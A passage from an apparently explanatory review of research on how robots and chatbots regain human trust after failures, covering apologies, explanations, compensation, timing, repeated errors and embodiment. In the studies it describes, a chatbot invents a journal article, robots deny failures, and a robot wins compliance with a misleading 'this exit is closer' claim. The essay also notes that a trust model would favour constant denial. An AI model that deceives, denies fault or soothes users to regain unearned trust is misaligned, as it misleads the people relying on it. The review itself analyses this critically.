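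The stakes were also low, since the stolen cup was supposedly worth $2 and a round of rock-paper-scissors was worth nothing. *scammed by robots* describes a harsher test, in which a robot adviser gave a false recommendation in the final round of a game and the participant lost all their winnings. Participants then thought worse of the adviser and of robots in general, at least for a while. If that holds elsewhere, one robot's bad behaviour could damage trust in others that have done nothing wrong.

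Hardly any of this research involves people who already know the robot. Lawrence asks whether people would get used to repeated violations or find them harder to bear. Either seems plausible. A nurse who has worked with a delivery robot for a year may step aside without thinking about it, or she may have complained about it repeatedly.

The other large gap in the research is how bystanders react. The Battleship participants judged cheating from the outside, but they watched a recording of strangers and had no reason to expect to meet the robot themselves. A patient who sees the delivery robot shove a visitor may meet it in the same corridor the next day. The presence of other people also changes how someone behaves with a robot. In the videos that Giuliani and colleagues analysed, people in groups laughed aloud an average of 0.30 times per error situation, compared with 0.05 for people alone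 with the robot. An experiment that tests people one at a time could therefore underestimate how funny a violation seems in company, and it can't detect whether one person's anger spreads to the rest of the ward.

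## Whether apologies and explanations restore trust

After a robot loses someone's trust, an apology or explanation usually recovers some of it, but not much. The main evidence is Esterwood and Robert's 2025 meta-analysis of 22 studies. Hindi reports that the overall effect was small but statistically significant, and that apologies and explanations did better than the other strategies. Esterwood describes the effect as "so small that it's not practically meaningful" and thinks researchers need to change direction.

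### How small a small effect is

Every study in the meta-analysis had a no-repair condition, without which the effect of an apology can be considerably overstated. Suppose trust in a delivery robot falls from 5.5 to 4 on a seven-point scale when it drops a tray, then rises to 4.5 after it apologises. If trust in an identical robot that says nothing rises to 4.25 over the same few minutes, the apology accounts for only 0.25 points of the 0.5-point rise.

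Dividing that quarter of a point by the standard deviation gives the effect size, which statisticians also call the standardised mean difference:

effect size = (average after repair − average after silence) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is the typical spread of answers within the two groups. If it is 1.25 points, the effect size is 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2. These figures are illustrative, not the meta-analysis's estimate. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

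An effect of 0.2 would be hard to notice in individual people. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had heard the apology would be more trusting about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the apology had no effect. This assumes that answers follow a bell curve.

An effect of 0.2 would also be hard to detect in an experiment. Researchers need almost 400 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. With 40 people in each group, they would miss it about six times out of seven. The studies in the meta-analysis averaged 171 participants, split across at least two conditions, so many were probably too small to detect such an effect on their own.

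Studies disagree about whether apologies repair trust. In *Having The Right Attitude*, Esterwood and Robert (2022) counted three studies in which apologies repaired trust, three in which they didn't, and one in which an apology backfired. In an experiment by Lee and colleagues, for example, a robot fetched the wrong item, and apologising did no more for trust than making no attempt at repair. If apologies have a small positive effect everywhere, small studies will often find no effect. They will rarely find harm, though, so the effect probably varies from one situation to another.

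Other summaries of the research sound more optimistic. Tabatabaei and colleagues write that explanations, apologies and promises have consistently been the most effective strategies, and that specific explanations work better than generic acknowledgements. This is compatible with the meta-analysis, because the best of several weak strategies can still be weak. Some of the optimism comes from studies that measured outcomes other than trust. Ashktorab and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found apologetic robots more likeable and were more willing to use them again, but someone can like a robot more without trusting it more.

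Esterwood's conclusion may be too pessimistic for some uses. An apology takes a robot two seconds, so a hospital whose delivery robot passes hundreds of visitors a week might be happy with a small benefit. His conclusion is more convincing when a team can't work without trust, because a nurse who has stopped using the robot probably won't start again after a quarter-point gain in trust.

Effects can also vary widely even when their average is small. An average of 0.2 could come from 22 studies that each found about 0.2, or from some repairs that helped a lot and others that did harm. Esterwood and Robert found that some strategies work better than others, but the same strategy can also have opposite effects depending on what the robot says.

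### When the explanation is the problem

An explanation sometimes reveals that the reason for a failure was worse than people had assumed. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues tested this in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025) with 44 students, most of them Dutch, who each went on two simulated military patrols. A virtual partner with an explosives sensor led the way and gave directions through a headset. The partner was a human soldier for half the students and a four-legged robot for the rest. A researcher in the next room controlled both.

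On each patrol, the partner first guided the student safely past an explosive. After its next instruction, a bomb went off a few metres ahead, startling the student but doing no harm. On one patrol, the partner then said it had failed to advise the student correctly because its sensor was too weak. On the other, it said it had advised the quickest route because "we were losing time". Both times, it acknowledged that it had exposed the student to danger.

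The students rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity on a scale from 1 to 5 at three points during each patrol.

| Judgement | Partner's explanation | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Weak sensor | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability | Chose the quickest route | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence | Weak sensor | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
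| Benevolence | Chose the quickest route | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity | Weak sensor | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity | Chose the quickest route | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When the partner blamed its sensor, students' ratings of its ability, benevolence and integrity all rose, and the last two almost fully recovered. When it explained its choice, its ability rating rose somewhat, but its integrity rating barely changed and its benevolence rating fell even further. Benevolence was rated 1.1 points higher after the sensor explanation than after the other, a difference of more than one standard deviation.

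That gap is much larger than the small effect in the meta-analysis, but it is between two explanations rather than between an explanation and silence. The comparison is fair because the same amount of time passed on both patrols and the ratings were almost equal just before the partner spoke.

The wording of the explanations could account for part of the gap. Only the partner with the weak sensor admitted to failing, and Kox and colleagues suggest that this may have made its explanation an apology. A partner that said "I was wrong to put speed first" might have lost less goodwill. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of a bad reason from the effect of not admitting fault.

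Kox and colleagues were surprised that ratings of the partner's ability rose after it admitted that its sensor was inadequate. They suggest that the admission may have made the partner seem aware of its situation and able to learn. Some students also distinguished between the partner and its equipment. One who had worked with the robot wrote, "It bases its decisions on what its sensors detect." This is generous to the robot, since its sensors are part of it and will be just as weak on the next patrol.

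Students responded to the human and robot partners in much the same way, which supports the view that people treat machines as they treat people. Kox and colleagues had expected students to forgive an error more readily if the human made it and a choice more readily if the robot made it. But both partners were animated figures that students couldn't talk to, and each group had only 22 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference.

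The partner that chose the quickest route put the mission ahead of one person's safety, though it hadn't broken a promise and wasn't selfish or malicious. The hospital's delivery robot similarly put punctuality ahead of the visitor on crutches. If the robot honestly explained that it was behind schedule, she would probably think less of it or of the hospital.

Kox and colleagues point out that the aim is calibrated trust, so a lower trust rating can be a sensible response to learning what a partner prioritizes. Anyone who judges the robot only by how much trust it regains would conclude instead that it should blame its sensor, whether or not that is true. Kim and colleagues had a similar worry about people accused of dishonesty, who had little to lose by denying it.

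It is less clear whether a bad reason also changes what people do. The students liked the partner less when it had chosen to take the risk, but the explanation made no reliable difference to how willing they were to take the partner on another mission.

### Making up for the loss

Apologies also seem to restore some kinds of trust better than others. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), people rated a robot on construction-style tasks after it succeeded, after it failed and after it apologised. After the apology, ratings of its communication recovered strongly, but ratings of its competence recovered only partly and ratings of its decision-making only modestly. This is unsurprising, since an apology is itself good communication but doesn't show that the robot can now do the job. For robots that provide information, the researchers suggest adding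 evidence that people can check, such as a photo of the workspace.

*A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* describes an online experiment in which people worked with a robot that repeatedly either performed badly or behaved immorally. Depending on the group, the robot then apologised, denied the problem, explained it, offered compensation or stayed silent. Compensation worked best. It increased people's trust and their willingness to work with the robot again, and it made them less uncomfortable.

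The experiment is especially relevant to norm violations because it included moral failures as well as a silent robot. Moral failures did more damage to people's moral trust and to their willingness to work with the robot again. Moral trust is the expectation that a robot will behave well and won't exploit the person relying on it, while performance trust is the expectation that it can do the task.

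*Trust in human-robot collaboration* (Nagy, 2023), a master's thesis at Utrecht University, describes what appears to be the same experiment. Participants played a game in which they searched for items with a robot teammate. Nagy was surprised to find no difference in how much the two kinds of failure damaged performance trust. In an earlier search game that Nagy describes, Robinette and colleagues had found that poor performance damaged performance trust more, while dishonesty damaged moral trust more. One possible reason for Nagy's result is that a robot that cheats its teammate also gives little help with the search, so people may trust it less both morally and as a performer.

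Compensation may work after a moral failure because it is harder to fake than regret. A dishonest person can easily express regret, but returning what someone lost at least removes the offender's gain.

But compensating people is easier in a game than in a hospital. A robot can repay lost points or coins exactly, whereas the visitor on crutches lost her balance and perhaps some of her confidence in using the corridor. A free lunch wouldn't restore either, and the offer might insult her.

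Ashktorab and colleagues, however, cite earlier work in which apologies that acknowledged and explained the failure did more for trust, and for people's willingness to return, than compensation alone, although compensation may have left people more satisfied at first. The robot in the search game also failed repeatedly, which could have made its apologies less convincing than a single apology. Compensation is therefore promising, especially for losses a robot can reverse, but so far it has much less evidence behind it than apologies do.

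In a related laboratory study, *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf (2025) compared apology, denial and compensation after a robot had either performed badly or shown a lack of integrity. Denial made people more uncomfortable than the other two responses after both kinds of failure. The research on people had suggested that denial might be the better response to an accusation of dishonesty, as it was for the accountant in Kim and colleagues' study. The new result doesn't directly contradict this, because people can be uncomfortable with a robot and still trust it.

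Results from other studies of denial conflict. *WSM-Aware HRI* cites experiments in which apologies that accepted blame led to more trust than denials, and in which denial was sometimes worse than no repair. But in the game described in *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair*, a robot repaired trust whether it denied its mistake, justified it, or promised to do better. The results may differ because people were surer about what had happened in some experiments than in others.

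Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf also found that people who were generally more trusting responded better to apologies. These people may need the least persuasion. If the robot is unreliable, they are also probably the most likely to trust it too much.

### The apologies people prefer from chatbots

The evidence on chatbots is newer, and much of it concerns which apology people like best. Ashktorab and colleagues showed participants short conversations between a chatbot and a fictional user called Alice. In one, the chatbot gave the wrong time for her reservation because it had ignored a time difference. In another, Alice said she enjoyed problem solving and teamwork, the chatbot suggested nursing or teaching, and she asked whether it would have said the same to a boy. In the third, the chatbot invented a journal article when she asked for a reference.

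After each mistake, participants chose between two apologies, which could be rote, explanatory or empathic. The rote apology was just "I'm sorry." The explanatory one added a cause, such as the time difference, and the empathic one described the effect on Alice, such as the inconvenience of a mixed-up reservation. The chatbot then corrected its mistake in the same words whichever apology it had given.

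To rank the apologies, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each option a strength based on how often people choose it over the others. If two apologies have strengths *a* and *b*, then:

P(first preferred to second) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

For example, if an explanatory apology had a strength of 2 and a rote one a strength of 1, people would choose the explanatory one two-thirds of the time.

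| Chatbot's mistake | Most to least preferred | Which differences were reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reservation time | Explanatory, empathic, rote | All of them |
| Gender-biased career advice | Empathic, explanatory, rote | Only empathic over each of the others |
| Invented journal article | Explanatory, empathic, rote | None |

People who chose an explanatory apology most often did so because they appreciated the explanation. Those who chose a rote apology mostly liked that it was short. Some people rejected explanatory apologies for including unnecessary information or excuses.

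After the biased advice, the explanatory apology did no better than a bare "I'm sorry". The chatbot blamed its assumption on stereotypes in its training data, and some participants thought this justified the sexism or shifted the blame. Like the patrol partner that was in a hurry, the chatbot gave a reason that didn't make its behaviour more acceptable. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend that an apology for bias should acknowledge the harm, take clear responsibility and explain the cause. But not everyone thought an apology was necessary. Many participants considered the biased advice a minor error, and one thought Alice was being too sensitive.

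Participants also differed in which apology they preferred. Those who enjoyed chatting with chatbots were more likely to choose the empathic apology, while those who wanted to understand and control a chatbot's behaviour tended to choose the explanatory one. People who saw less agency in chatbots were also more likely to prefer the empathic apology, which is the reverse of what one would expect if empathy worked only by convincing people that the chatbot had a mind. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that a warm tone may make up for what these people think a chatbot lacks.

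### Preferring an apology and trusting the chatbot again

None of these choices shows that an apology restored trust, because participants had to choose one of the two apologies even if neither would have made them trust the chatbot again. They couldn't choose a correction with no apology. They also never saw an apology fail, because Alice thanked the chatbot at the end of every conversation.

Participants seldom gave trust as a reason for choosing an apology. Only 4.5 percent said they chose an explanatory apology because it made the chatbot seem more trustworthy, and 2.55 percent said they chose an empathic one because it built trust.

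Ashktorab and colleagues asked whether people would trust the chatbot to answer correctly next time, but compared the answers by type of mistake, not by type of apology. People were more willing to trust the chatbot again after the wrong reservation time than after the biased advice or the invented article. In their comments on the invented article, some said their trust would depend on the chatbot's future performance, and others planned to change how they used it. One participant wouldn't have been angry but "would expect it to make a mistake again".

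That participant had a point. According to the explanatory apology for the invented article, the chatbot generates responses from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time. It would have generated the replacement article, offered in the next sentence, the same way. Such an explanation may be useful even if it doesn't repair trust, because it gives people a reason to check the next answer.

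Apologies can look less effective when studies measure trust or use directly than when they ask people which apology they prefer. In the *AI and Society* experiments, for example, the AI's plain apology restored neither confidence nor reliance. A company that chose its chatbot's apology by asking users which one they liked best could easily choose one that doesn't affect what they do next.

### How much trust an AI doctor regained

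In the AI doctor study by Chen and colleagues, participants rated their trust in AI doctors before reading about the fish oil consultation, after reading the doctor's questionable advice, and again after reading its attempt to put things right. Average trust fell from 5.35 to 3.19 on a seven-point scale, then rose to 3.88, recovering about a third of the loss.

The rise of 0.69 points can't be compared with the small effect in the meta-analysis, because the study lacked a no-repair condition. The rise looks like a medium-sized effect because it is about half the standard deviation of the changes in people's ratings.

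The choice of repair mattered much less. Trust recovered to 3.99 on average when the doctor blamed itself and to 3.77 when it blamed the user, a difference of about 0.18 standard deviations. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the differences between their strategies were small.

They also varied what the doctor offered next. It gave some participants a recommended dose and links to more information. It comforted others, calling them "Dear friend" and saying, "I'll always be here with you". Trust was slightly higher after comfort, though the researchers had expected information to help more.

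| What the doctor blamed | Trust after information | Trust after comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | 4.00 | 3.98 |
| The user | 3.54 | 3.99 |

On average, comfort worked better than information when the doctor blamed the user, and the two worked equally well when the doctor accepted the blame. People seem to have resented being blamed and then given a list of facts, while a few warm words made the blame easier to take.

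Comfort is the more worrying way to regain trust, though, because it gave people no better reason to believe the doctor's medical advice than before, whereas those who received a dose and links could check whether the doctor was now right. The questionnaire can't show whether the comforted people believed the advice more, because it averaged three questions about whether the doctor seemed trustworthy, whether it was competent and reliable, and whether it was willing to look after patients' health. Comfort may have changed only the last of these, much as the patrol partner's explanations affected benevolence much more than ability.

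The participants were unusually familiar with AI doctors. About three-quarters had consulted one more than ten times, which may explain their high initial trust. First-time users might have less trust to lose, or they might quit after the first bad answer. Chen and colleagues' participants were in China and most of Kox and colleagues' were Dutch, but the two experiments' tasks and failures differed too much for a comparison to show whether culture affects trust repair.

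Participants who trusted the doctor more after its repair attempt also said they were more likely to use AI doctors in future, which suggests that trust and use are related. But they answered both sets of questions in one sitting, about a consultation they had only imagined, and none had to decide whether to follow the doctor's next piece of advice.

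## What changes with timing and repeated failures

A robot that delivers lunch trays for years will fail many times, often in front of the same people. But most participants in the studies so far, including those who imagined consulting the AI doctor, judged one failure and one repair attempt. Some researchers have staged several failures in a row to test whether the third apology works as well as the first. Others have changed when the apology comes.

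### Three wrong boxes

In the best-known experiment on repeated failures, 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes and used an apology, a denial, an explanation or a promise to repair trust (Esterwood and Robert, 2023, *Three Strikes and you are out!*). None of the four strategies ever fully restored ratings of the robot's overall trustworthiness, ability or integrity. Apologies, explanations and promises restored ratings of its benevolence about equally well, and denials did worst on every measure.

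This is roughly the result one would hope for. An apology can show that a robot means well, but someone who has watched it fail three times has good evidence about its ability, and nothing the robot says should make them disregard that evidence.

The experiment stopped at three mistakes, and no strategy had fully repaired trust at any point, so the result doesn't show that anything special happens at the third. Robert's claim that it supports the adage "three strikes and you're out", quoted by Wadley in *Here's why we struggle to trust robots after a few mistakes*, therefore goes too far. Webb, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, suggest another possibility, that the robot failed again before trust had time to recover.

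Esterwood and Robert's 2022 experiment on attitudes to robots measured how much trust people lost in the robot with each mistake. A hundred people, in groups of 20, did the virtual warehouse task, and the robot fetched the wrong box on its third, sixth and ninth attempts out of ten. It then apologised, denied the mistake, explained it ("I see, that was the wrong serial number"), promised to do better or said nothing. Participants rated their trust just before and just after each wrong box.

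Compared with a robot that made no mistakes, the silent robot lost an extra 1.08 points of trust at the first mistake, 0.93 at the second and 1.00 at the third. People became no more or less tolerant of the mistakes as they were repeated. The repair strategy did not significantly change the size of the drop at any of the three mistakes, although its effect at the first was close to significant (p = 0.063).

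With 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect as small as the one the meta-analysis found. Esterwood and Robert also counted any rise in trust as zero, so a repair that left someone more trusting than before scored the same as one that held trust steady.

Before the task, participants had said how much they would enjoy working with a robot. Their answers affected how well the repairs worked only after the second mistake, and mainly for promises. The more they expected to enjoy it, the less trust they lost after a promise. Among those who expected to enjoy it least, a promise may have been the worst response.

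Esterwood and Robert explain this with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that experience contradicts. A promise lets an enthusiast keep believing that robots make good colleagues. They suggest that attitudes mattered only at the second mistake because people are still deciding how far to trust the robot at the first, have made up their minds by the second, and reconsider at the third.

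That explanation is elaborate given that only one of three tests was significant (p = 0.03). A simpler possible explanation is that the second mistake was the first time the robot broke its word, since it had said "I'll do better next time and get the right box" and then got the wrong one. Enthusiasts may have been willing to believe the same promise twice, but perhaps nobody was willing to believe it by the third mistake.

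### Why promises are risky

A robot that fetches the wrong box makes a performance error. If it has already promised to fetch the right one, the same mistake also violates a norm by breaking that promise, which gives people a reason to doubt the robot's integrity as well as its ability.

Nesset, Romeo and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Broken Promise?*, tested this online with a robot whose words repeatedly failed to match its gestures, as when a robot says "left" while pointing right. The robot apologised in different ways, sometimes adding a warning or a promise. When it broke a promise, people trusted it significantly less than when it had given only a general apology.

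*Broken Trust* (2024) describes a follow-up in which a human actor replaced the robot. Trust fell the first time the actor's words and gestures failed to match, but not when the mismatch happened again, regardless of which repair the actor had used. The choice of repair did affect trust after the robot's repeated failure. So people may hold a robot to what it says more strictly than a person, which supports the view that they judge machines by a different standard. The evidence is fairly weak because the comparison is between two separate experiments.

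Promises can also work well. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot's promise to improve raised trust significantly more than a simple explanation did. The two results are compatible if a promise gains some trust now and puts more at risk later. Suppose a promise gains a quarter of a point of trust, and breaking it costs one extra point. Then it pays only if the chance of another failure is below one in four:

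expected change in trust = 0.25 − (chance of another failure × 1)

These figures are only illustrative, but the warehouse robot failed three times in ten, so by this reasoning it should have made no promises about its future performance. The same applies to an agent whose conduct is likely to contradict its apology. In Wadley's article, Esterwood similarly recommends that a robot be sure it has mastered a task before it tries to regain trust.

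### The same fault again, or a new one

People can plan around a robot whose only fault is fumbling its grip. If it also freezes and puts things in the wrong place, they may conclude that the whole machine is unsound. Tabatabaei and colleagues tested this in the tangram experiment by showing 18 of their 54 participants the same failure three times, with six people for each type of failure. The other 36 saw one freeze, one misplaced piece and one failed grip, in varying order.

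According to the paper's abstract, repeating the same failure damaged trust and perceived intelligence less than failing in a new way. The difference in trust, however, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). People rated the robot as less intelligent when its second failure was of a new type, but that difference had disappeared by the third failure. The claim is still plausible, and a comparison with only 18 people in one group was unlikely to detect a modest effect.

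The severity of the failure mattered much more. People who saw all three types ranked the misplaced piece and the failed grip as more severe than the freeze, and their trust was clearly lower after those two. One participant thought the failed grip "made the robot look like it was broken". Others worried that a misplaced piece would cause trouble later in the puzzle, and one wondered whether the mistake was their own.

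The severity of the previous failure also affected trust, but it's hard to tell how. Tabatabaei and colleagues argue that trust falls most when a severe failure follows a mild one, because the mild one has led people to expect nothing worse, but their test of that combination wasn't significant (p = 0.19). Elsewhere they conclude that severe failures do lasting damage, which would make a severe failure worse when it follows another severe one.

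Findings also differ somewhat on whether the first failure does the most harm. *A matter of consequences*, which covers two studies of robot errors, found that errors had a greater effect on trust when they came at the beginning of an interaction or had severe consequences. In the tangram experiment, average trust fell by almost a point after the first failure and changed only slightly after the second and third. In the warehouse study, each mistake reduced trust by about the same amount.

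The tangram and warehouse results may reflect the same pattern. Warehouse participants rated the robot immediately before each mistake, after it had fetched some correct boxes. Tangram participants rated their robot after the first puzzle and then only after the puzzles that went wrong, not after the faultless ones in between. If trust rises while a robot performs well and drops by a similar amount at each failure, ratings taken only after failures will look flat.

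Over time, people can learn to trust an imperfect machine without any apology. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study in which professional dancers came to trust an unpredictable robot as they learned to anticipate its movements. In another study, logistics staff came to trust an AI planning system that still made mistakes, because they knew what to expect and could adjust its suggestions. The nurses who work with the delivery robot might also come to trust it if it always cut the same corner.

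### Noticing a mistake and putting it right

Tabatabaei and colleagues describe the tangram robot's three responses as levels of awareness: none when it carried on in silence, partial when it said something might have gone wrong and asked for help, and full when it named the fault and, except after a freeze, fixed it.

Full awareness did at most slightly better than partial awareness, and the difference wasn't reliable for either a misplaced piece or a failed grip. If the physical fix had accounted for most of the effect, the difference should have been clear. The robot's words therefore probably mattered a good deal, although a cleaner test would have included a robot that named its fault and left the piece where it was.

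Asking for help may have worked partly because it told participants whether to step in. When the robot stayed silent, they often couldn't tell, and one wrote, "I didn't know what I should do next." Some people enjoyed being asked. Others thought the robot was handing them its own job, and one was troubled that it could recognise a mistake but not fix it.

The researchers had also told everyone beforehand that the robot could detect some of its own mistakes and would try to correct any it fully detected. Its silence may therefore have looked like a second failure, because it seemed to have missed a mistake it was supposed to catch. People who expect less of a robot might mind its silence less.

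Neither kind of awareness helped after the 15-second freeze. The robot had already started moving again, so there was nothing to fix, and one participant had taken the pause for "processing time". Tabatabaei and colleagues write that admitting to the freeze reduced trust, but the differences were too small to show that. A safer conclusion is that the robot gained nothing by apologising for a pause that many people hadn't counted as a failure.

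Other evidence favours robots that fix their own mistakes. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment in which robots that fixed their mistakes without asking restored trust better than robots that waited for permission or did nothing. They also cite an online study in which people trusted a robot more when it attempted a repair, even an imperfect one, than when it did nothing.

### Choosing the moment

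*Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015) found that a robot may do better to apologise when it next needs someone's trust than to apologise straight away, as people usually do. Harland and colleagues cite this study as a warning about overtrust.

Participants moved a character through a virtual office, following a robot to a meeting room. The robot led some of them there directly and took others on a pointless detour through another room. A fire alarm then went off, and they had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed towards an unmarked exit, while an exit sign pointed to another at about the same distance. Among the 319 people analyzed, 71 percent of those who had been led directly followed the robot, compared with 24 percent of those who had been taken on a detour.

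In some groups, the robot tried to repair trust with a message in a speech bubble. When it apologised for the delay or promised to be a better guide "next time" just after reaching the meeting room, people weren't reliably more likely to follow it later. When it apologised or promised to be a better guide "this time" during the emergency, people followed it about as often as they followed the robot that had never gone wrong. An empty speech bubble didn't have this effect, so the message wasn't working just by attracting attention.

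Robinette and colleagues suggest that "next time" may never come, while "this time" concerns a decision the person is making right now. Late promises worked reliably better than early ones, but the difference between late and early apologies could be due to chance (p = 0.089).

The robot could also regain people's trust during the emergency by saying "This exit is closer." That wasn't really true, and people had no time to check it. The late apologies didn't give anyone new evidence that the robot knew the way either. A message given as people decide what to do may be the most effective way to repair trust, and also the easiest to misuse.

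In a follow-up with more variations, Nayyar and Wagner (2018), in *When Should a Robot Apologize?*, found a large effect of timing again.

| When the repair message appeared | Share who followed the robot |
|---|---|
| On reaching the meeting room | 23% |
| On reaching the meeting room, with a shorter wait before the emergency | 33% |
| During the emergency | 70% |
| During the emergency, for only 5 seconds | 68% |
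| During the emergency, for only 3 seconds | 53% |
| During the emergency, with a shorter wait beforehand | 58% |
| On reaching the meeting room, with no emergency | 42% |
| On leaving the meeting room, with no emergency | 50% |

Shortening a questionnaire in the middle of the simulation reduced the wait. If people forget both apologies and mistakes, a shorter wait should make an early apology more effective, and a late one less effective because the mistake is fresher. The percentages moved in those directions, but neither change was reliable.

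When the researchers simply asked people to leave the building, the timing of the message made no reliable difference. Perhaps people under pressure consider fewer things and give more weight to whatever is in front of them. If so, the advice to save an apology for the next decision may not apply to a nurse calmly choosing whether to hand over a tray.

Nayyar and Wagner could also have exaggerated the effect by excluding the 234 of their 558 participants who failed to identify the robot's message afterwards. In the main emergency version, anyone who followed the robot kept its message in view, while someone who ran straight for the exit sign might barely have read it, failed the check and been excluded. That would raise the share of followers even if the apology had changed nobody's mind. The exclusions can't explain the whole effect, because people still followed more often after a 3-second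 message than after an early one, but the true gap may be smaller than 47 points. Robinette and colleagues used a similar check, which 29 percent of their participants failed.

### Explaining a refusal as it happens

A robot can also speak while it is failing someone. In Webb and colleagues' experiment, 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate that they needed for the larger fires. Halfway through, the robot refused to come when called. It told half the players "I'm busy" and the other half that it couldn't come because it had to help someone evacuate first. In both versions the robot really was helping someone evacuate, out of the player's sight, and it was available again 30 seconds later.

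| Trust in the robot, from 1 to 10 | "I'm busy" | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to limit the loss of trust right after the robot's refusal, but by the end of the game the players who had heard it trusted the robot almost as much as before. An experimenter who had measured trust only right after the refusal would have concluded that the explanation hardly worked. Webb and colleagues suggest that people react emotionally to a refusal first and consider the reason for it later.

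This robot also had a good reason, because it had put a stranger's safety ahead of the player's convenience. The patrol partner in Kox and colleagues' study lost goodwill when it explained that it had put speed ahead of a student's safety. A robot that is late because it stopped to help a patient should probably explain itself at once, but one that is late because it took a detour has less to gain from doing so.

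A longer questionnaire that players filled in before and after the game gave a weaker result. Scores fell by 6.35 points among those told "I'm busy" and by 5.79 among those given the reason. Only the larger fall was statistically significant, but the two were nearly the same size.

The experiment also doesn't show when a robot should speak, because both messages came at the same moment. Robinette's late apologies came after the violation, when people were deciding whether to trust the robot again, not during it, as Webb and colleagues describe. A robot could explain itself immediately and repeat the explanation when it next asks for trust, but none of these experiments tested that.

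### Trust over sixty deliveries

The longest sequence of decisions comes from *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, in which people made 60 simulated deliveries of hospital medicine. For each delivery, they either sent a robot on its own or steered it themselves. On its own, the robot succeeded three times out of four. After a failure, it gave a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial.

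The researchers fitted a hidden Markov model to the choices of 16 people. A model of this kind assumes that a person is always in one of a few states that nobody can observe directly, and works out the states from what the person does. Here the states were high trust and low trust, and the model estimated this probability:

P(next trust state | current trust state, person's choice, outcome, robot's message)

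| What happened | Chance that low trust becomes high | Chance that high trust stays high |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeded | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Robot failed, long explanation | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| Robot failed, apology and promise | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| Robot failed, short explanation | 0.00 | 0.83 |
| Robot failed, denial | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Person steered the robot | 0.00 | 0.14 |

A long explanation was the best message for rebuilding trust, but a successful delivery rebuilt it about twice as often. Denial was best at preventing a loss of trust. People with low trust chose to steer the robot themselves about half the time, and in the model, trust never recovers while they are steering. Robert similarly warns in Wadley's article that people may work around a robot they no longer trust.

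These estimates make it possible to calculate how each message would work over a long series of simple deliveries. In the high-trust state, people always sent the robot alone on simple deliveries. If it denied every failure, the chance of losing their trust on any one delivery would be 0.25 × 0.12, or 3 percent. In the low-trust state, they sent it alone 51 percent of the time, so the chance of regaining trust would be 0.51 × 0.75 × 0.21, or about 8 percent. In the long run:

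share of time in high trust = chance of regaining trust / (chance of regaining trust + chance of losing it)

The model's estimate of trust is about 73 percent for a robot that always denies its failures, 65 percent for short explanations, 59 percent for long explanations and 51 percent for an apology with a promise. A designer who used the model only to maximise trust would therefore choose denial every time. The researchers plan to use the model to adjust people's trust in real time, but they advise against denial when the robot is at fault.

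Denial might not keep working outside the experiment. Each delivery used a robot with a different name, so no robot denied repeated failures or broke its own promise. The denials were also hard to check, since participants couldn't know whether anyone had been there to receive the medicine. The exact percentages deserve little weight because the experiment had only 16 participants and no silent robot for comparison.

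The scoring shows why more trust isn't always better. Participants earned 50 points when a robot succeeded alone, lost 100 when it failed, and earned 30 for steering it themselves. With a 75% success rate, sending the robot alone earned 0.75 × 50 − 0.25 × 100 = 12.5 points on average, less than half of what steering earned. Steering took more effort, but participants were told to aim for the highest score, so they should have trusted the robot less.

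## Whether a body and a human-like manner matter

Many of the robots in the experiments on timing and repeated failure were simulations on a screen, including the warehouse robot, the guide in the office fire and the robots that delivered hospital medicine. If a physical body changes how people respond to a machine, those results may not hold for a real delivery robot. Results from real robots may also not hold for an agent that exists only as text or a voice.

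### In the room or on a screen

To isolate the effect of a robot's physical presence, one study had people move books with the same humanoid robot, either beside them or over a live video feed. People greeted the robot and cooperated with it readily in both cases, but they were more likely to comply with an unusual request when the robot was in the room. They also gave the robot in the room more personal space and found it more pleasant to work with.

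The researchers used compliance with the unusual request as a measure of trust. This measure is imperfect because people may find it more awkward to refuse a robot standing next to them.

Li (2015), in *The benefit of being physically present*, surveyed experiments that compared robots in the room, robots on video and virtual characters. Robots in the room had the advantage. People responded in much the same way to robots and virtual characters when both appeared on a screen. Sharing a room with the machine therefore seems to matter more than whether it has a body.

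The effect of a physical body on trust is less clear than its effects on compliance and liking. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) describes Deng and colleagues' review of 65 studies, in which people thought better of physical robots than of virtual agents and sometimes did better at a task with them. But the paper also cites studies that found no reliable difference in trust between a robot and its virtual version, or between a robot and a smart speaker.

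A body can also make a machine more useful without making it more trusted. In *The Physical Presence of a Robot Tutor Increases Cognitive Learning Gains*, 100 people solved puzzles. Some got personalised advice from a robot in the room, from a video of the robot or from its voice alone, and those with the robot in the room learned the most.

In Robinette's evacuation experiments, everyone in the real building followed the robot, even after it had guided them badly, but only about a quarter of people in the virtual office followed the robot after a detour. The real building also had smoke and experimenters, so the robot's body is only one possible explanation for the difference.

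If physical presence does make people more compliant, an agent that works by text may have less power to pressure them into a bad decision. Experiments on interruptions, insults and broken promises have obvious equivalents for such an agent, but experiments on personal space don't, because it can't push past anyone in a corridor.

### One language model as text, voice and robot

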